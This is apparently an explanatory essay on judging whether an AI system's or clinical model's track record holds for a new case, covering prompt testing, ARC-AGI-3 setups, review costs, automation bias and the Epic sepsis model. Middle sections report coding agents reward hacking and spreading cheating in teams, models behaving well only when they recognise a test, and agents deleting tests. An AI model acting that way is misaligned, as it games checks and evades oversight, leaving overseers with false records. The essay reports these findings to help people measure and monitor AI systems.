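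Its R² on a particular task can be far from 0.49, even though all eight tasks fit the description "predict whether this change will help". It was 0.94 on a task that involved recognising abusive comments and 0.39 on one that involved identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. These figures are rough because each task had only about 34 ideas, but chance would not easily produce a gap as large as the one between 0.94 and 0.39.

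Broad knowledge of a subject doesn't guarantee that an AI system will do well on a particular task within it. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found very large differences in performance between prediction tasks built from the same dataset, which broad subject expertise did not explain. It warns against the common practice of checking that a model predicts the recorded facts about a group of people and then using it to predict a fact that nobody recorded. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) similarly notes that a language model may define a metaphor correctly and then misclassify examples, whereas a person who can define a metaphor can nearly always spot one.

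People's performance is uneven in this way too. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people and language models both did well on a problem where soup gets warmer, and both did badly on a version where the soup is on a table and gets colder. Changing a single word could raise or lower accuracy for both. But everyone has a lifetime's experience of how other people go wrong, and no one has that with AI systems. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use if its weak spots are hard to infer. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar.

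### Why a few tests can certify code but not a prompt

Programmers often trust a short program after it passes a handful of tests, usually rightly. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples* why the same confidence is misplaced for a prompt, meaning written instructions that a language model carries out anew for each case. They collected 700 ordinary programs and 700 prompts for the same 70 tasks, and ran each program and prompt on about 100 cases.

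The ordinary programs were nearly all perfect or useless. Many of the prompts were nearly perfect, with success rates spread over the range in between. To see why this matters, let θ be a program's true success rate. After a passes and b failures, Bayes' rule gives:

P(θ, given the results) ∝ P(θ) × θᵃ × (1 − θ)ᵇ

The term P(θ) is how common each success rate was before anyone ran the tests. Suppose that half of all ordinary programs always work and half never do. One pass is enough to prove that a program always works. Now suppose that prompts come in four equally common kinds, with success rates of 100%, 90%, 70% and 40%. After three passes, the chance that a prompt is perfect is only 47%, and there is a 19% chance that its success rate is 70% or lower. The same three passes can therefore support different conclusions, depending on how common each success rate is in the collection that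 the program or prompt came from.

If the manager's coding agent writes a program and the company then runs only that program, the manager can learn a lot from a few well-chosen tests. If the company instead asks a language model to do the task again for every customer, the manager needs many more tests.

Zheng and colleagues also show how to use records from similar tasks without relying on them too much. Their method finds past tasks worded like the new one, then looks for earlier prompts that succeed and fail on the same cases as the new prompt. It uses those prompts' success rates as a starting estimate. It gives less weight to an earlier prompt whose record disagrees with the new prompt's own results, and caps each one's weight at that of about 40 test cases. The method, a form of shrinkage, predicted success better than using every past record or using none.

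The method counts two prompts as similar if they fail in the same places, whether or not they look alike to a person. A company can apply the same idea by comparing its agent's errors on a small sample of new tasks with its errors on old ones before deciding which old record to rely on.

### The setup is part of the record

A doctor would not combine the results of a drug at two very different doses. For an AI system, the equivalent of the dose is its setup, the software around the model that controls which tools the model has and what it remembers.

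ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra in two setups, described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The other setup uses features that OpenAI built for its own models: the model's hidden reasoning is kept from one step to the next, and software condenses the conversation when it gets long. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the other.

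Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows the same gap. ARC Prize's results table lists its score as 100%, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it reached this score only with the special setup. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%.

The effect of one setting can also depend on another. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort ARC Prize tested. With the standard setup, it scored 62.7% at the highest effort, 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with none. Somebody who had tested only the highest effort and none would have wrongly expected the low-effort score to fall between the two.

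Even before GPT-6, OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed over which kind of score is fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that developers of commercial products adapt the setup to the model, so testing with a generic setup understates the performance customers get. ARC Prize replied that a common setup makes comparisons between models fair.

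Both are right, because they answer different questions. Using the same setup for every model lets a buyer rank them, but predicting how a model will perform at work requires the setup that will run there. If the company's own software discards the model's reasoning after every step, the 100% record belongs to a different system from the one the company will use. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the way OpenAI presented the 99.9%, but ARC Prize had published both figures on launch day. The problem for users is that people repeat a headline number more readily than the conditions behind it.

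### When competence does carry over

Past performance is still useful evidence, and AI systems can generalise. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on games whose rules they have to discover for themselves. On the standard setup, the best score by an OpenAI model rose from 7.8% in July 2026 to 62.7% in September and 70.3% in November. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. A poor record can therefore go out of date, just as a good one can. A manager who tried an agent in July, saw it fail and ruled out agents for that kind of work may be passing up a system that can now do it.

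Success on one set of tasks can also predict success on another quite accurately. In the language study, predictions for a language left out of the data used to fit the equation had a correlation of 0.96 with the models' actual scores. The typical error was 6 points, about two fifths smaller than the error of a simple guess based on averages.

The prediction works because a model's score depends mostly on how strong the model is and how hard the language is. Larger models did better across languages, and models of every size tended to do better in languages with a lot of text on the web. The correlation is high partly because the models differed so much in size, which makes them easy to rank. Although the typical error was small, the prediction for Apertus-70B in English was off by 52 points.

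A study in *Nature* applies this reasoning to tasks in general. *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026) describes the method, which scores each task on 18 kinds of demand, such as attention, reasoning and how unusual the task is. Running a model on many scored tasks produces a profile of how much of each demand it can handle. Comparing that profile with the demands of a new task gives a prediction of how the model will perform on it.

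Suppose a model reliably handles tasks up to level 4 in reasoning, but only up to level 2 in specialist knowledge. It will probably solve a level 3 logic puzzle unlike any in its record, but fail on a question about an obscure tax rule, even if the wording resembles questions it has answered. It is therefore better to ask whether a new task demands more of any ability than the old ones did, rather than whether it looks like them. The researchers use the same idea to explain why studies have disagreed about whether AI can reason, since the tests demanded very different levels of reasoning.

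The method can't account for a demand that nobody scored, just as an audit can't compare groups that nobody recorded. A profile of abilities also describes only what a system can do, so it doesn't predict whether a system that can fix a bug properly will do so when cheating is easier.

### Whether good conduct carries over

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments on that situation. Reward hacking means getting the reward for a task without doing what the task was for. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail that test, or report the fault. Cheating meant writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

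When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from earlier rounds and labelled it accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the file was empty, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated. The team instructions also included a sentence that the lone agents had not seen, saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated, so the higher rate did not depend on having teammates.

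With 68 agents, the true rate could be anywhere from about 33% to 56%, but it is clearly far above 7%. The programming problems were the same, but one sentence that a manager could easily write without much thought made a rare kind of misconduct common. Tasks that include such a sentence are a hidden subgroup, defined by an incentive, that no one could identify from a description such as "solve programming problems".

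Seeing others cheat had a still larger effect. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Labelling the cheat as rejected did little to prevent this, and the agents went on cheating in new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This problem is rare in drug trials, because one patient's tablet does not usually change how another patient responds. A company that tests its agents one at a time and then deploys them as a team is relying on a record from a different setting.

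Such a record can also look clean by luck. Suppose that one bug in 50 has a faulty test that makes cheating possible, so the agent with 200 fixes has met four of them. If it cheats on 7% of such bugs, there is a 75% chance that it hasn't cheated yet. Even if it cheats on 44% of them, there is a 10% chance. Only those four bugs provide evidence about whether the agent cheats when it can. Unless somebody reads the code, a cheat counts as a success, because it passes the test.

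### When a system can recognise a test

Developers try to measure such conduct before release by testing a model in situations designed to elicit misbehavior. This works only if the model behaves in the test as it would in actual use. A model may detect that a scenario is artificial, for example because the company in it has an implausible name or the files contain only the material meant to elicit misbehavior.

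Suppose a model exceeds its permissions in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests as tests and always behaves well in those. It would commit about ten violations in 500 real tasks. In 500 tests, an evaluator should expect one violation and has a 37% chance of seeing none. An evaluator who saw none would use the rule of three to put the rate below 0.6%, which is less than a third of the true rate in real tasks. Running 5,000 tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the violation rate in tests, which is about 0.2%.

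As with race labels in emergency notes, an evaluator can compare matched versions of the same task, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible. If the violation rate is higher with fewer signs, the ordinary test results are too favourable. Equal rates are only partly reassuring, because the evaluator can remove only the signs that somebody has noticed. Checking samples of the system's real work avoids this problem but finds violations only after they have happened.

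These limits matter most where a single failure could be disastrous. In October 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

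METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason applies to the models METR considered and gets weaker as models become more capable. Similarly, a drug that has harmed nobody at a low dose may be harmless, or the dose may have been too small to do anything, and a doctor can't tell which from the low-dose record before she raises the dose.

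## Deciding whether to rely on the record for the case at hand

A manager with a new bug and a doctor with a new patient both have to act before they know whether a good record will hold in this case. They can work through the same six steps.

1. State what the record covers: the version of the system, the kinds of case, the place and dates, and what counted as a correct result.
2. List the features of this case that would change the right action, such as the machine that took an X-ray.
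3. Count the past cases that share those features.
4. Estimate the error rate among them, with its interval. If there are only a few, use shrinkage to combine their rate with that of similar cases.
5. Look for warning signs in the case itself, such as a blurred film or a low confidence score.
6. Rely on the result, have someone check it, refer the case to someone who will handle it from scratch, or gather more evidence first.

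Often the record contains no similar cases, so the system is untested on cases like this one. For a treatment, the doctor estimates benefit and harm among similar patients instead of an error rate. She can check her decision by starting the treatment and following the patient closely, but this works only if she can stop the treatment before the harm is done.

### The cost of errors and the cost of checks

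Suppose a coding agent has fixed 2,000 bugs, and 40 of the fixes (2%) were wrong. The next bug is in the company's payments code, where the agent has made 100 fixes and got 10 of them (10%) wrong. A wrong fix that nobody notices costs 100 hours of later repairs. A review takes a programmer 5 hours and catches 90% of wrong fixes. With p for the error rate:

cost of relying = 100p

cost of checking = 5 + 10p

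The 10p is the cost of the errors that the reviewer misses.

| | At the agent's overall 2% | At the payments rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Rely | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| Check | 5.2 hours | 6 hours |

A manager who looked only at the overall record would skip a review that saves 4 hours on average. The two options cost the same when:

p = cost of a check ÷ (share of errors caught × cost of an error) = 5 ÷ (0.9 × 100) = 5.6%

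If a wrong fix cost 1,000 hours, the break-even rate would fall to about 0.6%, and the manager should have every fix reviewed.

The error rate on payments code may be uncertain. If the agent had made only 40 fixes there and got 4 wrong, the observed rate would still be 10%, but the 95% interval would run from 4% to 23%. If the manager counts the overall record as 50 extra fixes with one wrong, the combined estimate is 5 wrong in 90, or 5.6%, which is exactly the break-even rate. If payments code is so unlike the rest that the overall record should count as only 10 fixes, the estimate is 4.2 wrong in 50, or 8.4%, and a review is worth its cost.

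When the estimate is this close to the break-even rate, the choice makes little difference for one bug, but it matters more when many similar bugs are still to come. Suppose the true payments rate is equally likely to be 2% or 10%. Reviewing every fix takes 5.6 hours per bug on average, and relying on the record takes 6. A manager who knew the true rate would spend 2 hours per bug if it were 2% and 6 if it were 10%, an average of 4. Knowing the rate would save 1.6 hours per bug, or 1,600 hours over the next 1,000 bugs. Checking 100 old payments fixes would take 500 hours and would usually show which rate is right.

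A weaker reviewer also changes the answer. If the reviewer catches only half of the wrong fixes, checking and relying both take 10 hours at the payments rate. If the reviewer catches 90% but spoils 2% of the correct fixes, the break-even rate rises from 5.6% to 7.6%.

Referral can then be the best choice. Suppose a programmer can write the fix from scratch in 8 hours and gets 1% of such fixes wrong, for a total of 9 hours including the expected loss from errors. That is more than the 6 hours for a good review, but less than the total for either relying on the agent or using the reviewer who misses half of the errors.

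### Testing the warning signs

A warning sign is useful if errors are more common when it appears. Suppose 100 of the agent's 1,000 payments fixes are wrong, and it reports low confidence on 60% of the wrong fixes and 20% of the correct ones. That makes 60 wrong fixes and 180 correct ones with low confidence, so 25% of the low-confidence fixes would be wrong. Among the other 760, 40 would be wrong, or 5.3%. That is just below the break-even rate, so the manager could stop reviewing them. If low confidence were equally common on wrong and correct fixes, the error rate would be 10% with or without it.

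Some plausible signs fail this test. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded attempts by coding agents to resolve real software issues. Many issues had several attempts, so the researchers could use the success rate in half of an issue's attempts to predict the results of the rest. Across issues, this success rate ranked successful attempts above failed ones with an AUC of 0.97. The agents tended to solve a given issue either nearly every time or hardly ever.

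A past success rate gives two attempts on the same issue the same score, so it can't show which will succeed. The researchers tested whether an attempt's early steps could predict its outcome. They tried counting the agent's actions, analysing the text of its first step, and training a small language model to read the log. After 20,000 tokens (word fragments), the language model compared attempts on the same issue no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.50 (interval 0.48 to 0.51), although in the largest collection seven attempts in eight had already run a test by then. Counting actions did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.56 after 60,000 tokens, but by then more than three quarters of the attempts had finished.

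Acting on such a monitor can reduce the number of issues solved. In the largest collection, with a limit of 75,000 tokens per issue, letting every attempt continue solved 46.2% of issues, while stopping attempts with below-median scores and starting again solved 41.5%. Continuing solved more issues at a lower cost in 216 of the 224 combinations of agent, limit and stopping rule. A restart discards what the agent has learned about the code. Srinivasan and colleagues cite another system in which restarting from nothing raised the success rate from 66.6% to only 66.8%, while keeping the edits from abandoned attempts raised it to 71.8%.

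The manager should therefore put more effort into choosing which tasks to hand over than into watching how each one starts. But the AUC of 0.97 requires earlier attempts on the same issue, which the manager will rarely have. For issues in unfamiliar software projects, simple features of the description gave an AUC of only about 0.57. The study also concerns whether a fix works, and the manager can still find misconduct in a log, such as an agent deleting a test it was supposed to pass.

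The model's own forecast is another possible sign. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at ranking the tasks they could do above those they couldn't. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and ranked tasks better, while the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

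The researchers then offered each model nine tasks in turn, paying a dollar for success and charging a dollar for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. All the models remained overconfident after seeing their own failures, but some, including the Claude Sonnet models, learned to decline more tasks and earned much more. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every task and roughly broke even.

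The models' forecasts did not reliably improve as they worked through a task. On 499 longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, partly because their confidence slowly rose even on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

A manager can correct for overconfidence if the ranking is informative. When a model estimates a 90% chance of success and 75% of such tasks succeed, the manager should use 75%. The correction has to come from the company's own results, and it may not hold for the next model. The study covered models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it provides little guidance about newer ones.

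### Unusual inputs and abstention

Software can also check whether a new case resembles those in the record. A common method turns each case into an embedding and measures the distance between the new case and the most similar past cases. It flags the new case if that distance is larger than it is for, say, 99% of past cases. This would catch a knee X-ray sent to a chest program by mistake.

A system can also abstain, or withhold its answer, when its confidence is low. Suppose a program makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and 30 of them are among the 200 cases where it is least confident. If it abstains on those 200, its error rate falls from 5% on all 1,000 cases to 2.5% on the remaining 800, but someone else has to handle the 200.

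Neither method reliably protects a patient in a weak subgroup. A detector of unusual inputs measures resemblance to past cases, and the program may have done badly on those too. In the chest X-ray audit by Bissoto and colleagues, one discovered group had unusually many patients with tubes and other support devices. The model was right on 91% of the group's films but found only 15% of the enlarged hearts. These figures imply that about 8% of the group had an enlarged heart, so a program that called every heart normal would have been right about as often. The audit used the model's predictions to form groups, which may explain some of the low sensitivity. Still, a film from such a group can look routine, resemble many earlier films and get a confident answer, so only counting errors among similar patients would reveal the danger.

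Abstention can also change what people do. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute breathing failure, using 45 real cases. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of them. The researchers compared decisions on the diagnoses that the AI had mostly got wrong.

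| | No AI | Wrong AI predictions shown | AI abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the AI abstained, clinicians gave unneeded treatment about as often as they did without AI, but they still missed more of the treatments that patients needed. They may have taken abstention on a disease as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though all of them had confirmed that they understood what abstention meant. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the difference. A hospital should still test abstention with its own staff, because a simulation that assumes they will behave as they do without AI may make abstention look safer than it is.

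### When the reviewer trusts the record too

The cost calculation assumed a reviewer who catches 90% of errors. A good record can lower that share, because people check less carefully when they expect the answer to be right. Psychologists call this automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

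The last column below applies the radiologists' results to the coding example, using their accuracy after a wrong suggestion as the share of errors caught.

| Experience | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 25% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 20% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 11% |

If reviewers behaved like this, checking the payments fixes would cost more than it saved, even with the most experienced group. Real errors may be easier or harder to spot than these simulated ones, so a company should test its own reviewers by planting known errors among the cases they check.

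Wrong AI advice can still mislead clinicians who have been trained in AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Explanations may not help either. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which biased models reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, even when the explanation highlighted irrelevant parts of the image.

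Other experiments found a smaller effect or none. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists gained 3% in accuracy from correct advice and lost 7% from incorrect advice. They had given their own answer before seeing the AI's, which may have protected them. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that wrong advice about skin disease did not mislead primary care clinicians, although people without medical training deferred to it. The harm from over-reliance therefore varies and needs to be measured. Asking reviewers to record their own judgement first is an easy precaution, though these studies don't prove that it works.

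One possible remedy is to tell people where a system is weak. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They recruited 225 people online to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Those who got AI help were told that it was 90% accurate. It was right only 40% of the time on one kind of item and 20% on another, and some participants saw a warning with the relevant figure whenever such an item appeared.

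People who saw the warnings did significantly better than people without AI on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images. They were not significantly more accurate overall on any of the three tasks than people who saw the AI's answers without warnings. With about 25 people per condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The warnings clearly helped with one pair of woodpeckers, which people could tell apart unless a wrong answer misled them. They made no significant difference on the flagged hotel reviews, apparently because people didn't know what to do instead. If a program is right 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question, choosing the opposite answer would be right 80% of the time. A warning should therefore include an instruction. For example, "Send bedside films to a radiologist" is more useful than "59% accurate on bedside films".

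### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the software company Epic released a model that estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. When researchers tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the AUC was 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

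The two AUC figures measure performance on different tasks. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the American health authorities and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Antibiotics were also one of the model's inputs, so an order for them could be a sign that somebody had already noticed the disease, like the chest drain in the pneumothorax data.

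The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined results from 922,754 cases and reported an AUC of 0.65. Across nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

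In 2022, Epic released a revised model that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had all tuned it first.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
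| Cut-off that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that cut-off | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new model did better than the old one at every site, and its AUC was in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But a hospital can't rely on another's results. If Michigan used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would find fewer than 60% of its cases. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't give them a reliable score. They made up nearly a third of sepsis cases at Michigan, and the AUC of 0.82 doesn't include them.

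The record also depends on how researchers count predictions. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within 12 hours, the AUC fell to between 0.75 and 0.85, and staff would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one true case. A nurse who must answer each alert needs those figures more than the per-visit AUC.

### Keeping the record current

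Complaints are a poor measure of a deployed system's error rate because they include only the errors that somebody notices. If an agent makes 200 errors in 10,000 tasks and users report 30, the apparent error rate is 0.3% instead of 2%. Reviewing a random sample of apparently successful tasks gives a better estimate. If a careful review of 300 such tasks finds six errors, the rate is probably between 0.9% and 4.3%. A hospital should also recheck some of the films its program cleared, since a missed disease may go unnoticed for months. Rare subgroups need extra sampling, and the overall estimate should then weight each group's result by its true share of cases.

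The manager should also track the case mix, because a larger share of payments fixes would raise the overall error rate even if the agent stayed the same. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for running models in hospitals, distinguishes this kind of change in the inputs from changes in how common the outcome is and in how the inputs relate to the outcome. When the relationship between inputs and outcome changes, the old subgroup rates no longer apply, and reweighting them won't help.

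In medicine, the response to a prediction can change the outcome. If a model identifies people at high risk of HIV and preventive drugs keep them uninfected, its predictions will look like false alarms. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that this distortion grows as the model works better. Hiding the predictions for a few randomly chosen patients would solve the measurement problem, but it could deprive those patients of useful care.

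A model can also appear accurate because it harms patients. Suppose it predicts that certain cancer patients will die soon whatever their doctors do, so the doctors withhold treatment that would have helped, and the patients die as predicted. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can cause this kind of harm and still rank patients well by risk after hospitals adopt it. Hospitals therefore need to track how patients fare as well as whether the predictions come true.

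After a model update, the count of successes should restart from zero. The old record can still serve as a starting estimate, with limited weight. Rerunning a saved set of old cases, both successes and failures, will show whether the new version has lost any abilities. Running both versions on the same new cases is better. The four health systems kept the old sepsis model running silently after the new one replaced it, which let Wong and colleagues compare the two on the same patients.

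A cautious manager might have every payments fix reviewed after an update until the new version has gone long enough without an error. By the rule of three, 54 correct fixes in a row would put the error rate below the 5.6% break-even point. Because the reviewer misses a tenth of the errors, the manager should wait for about 60 fixes in a row in which the reviewer finds no error.
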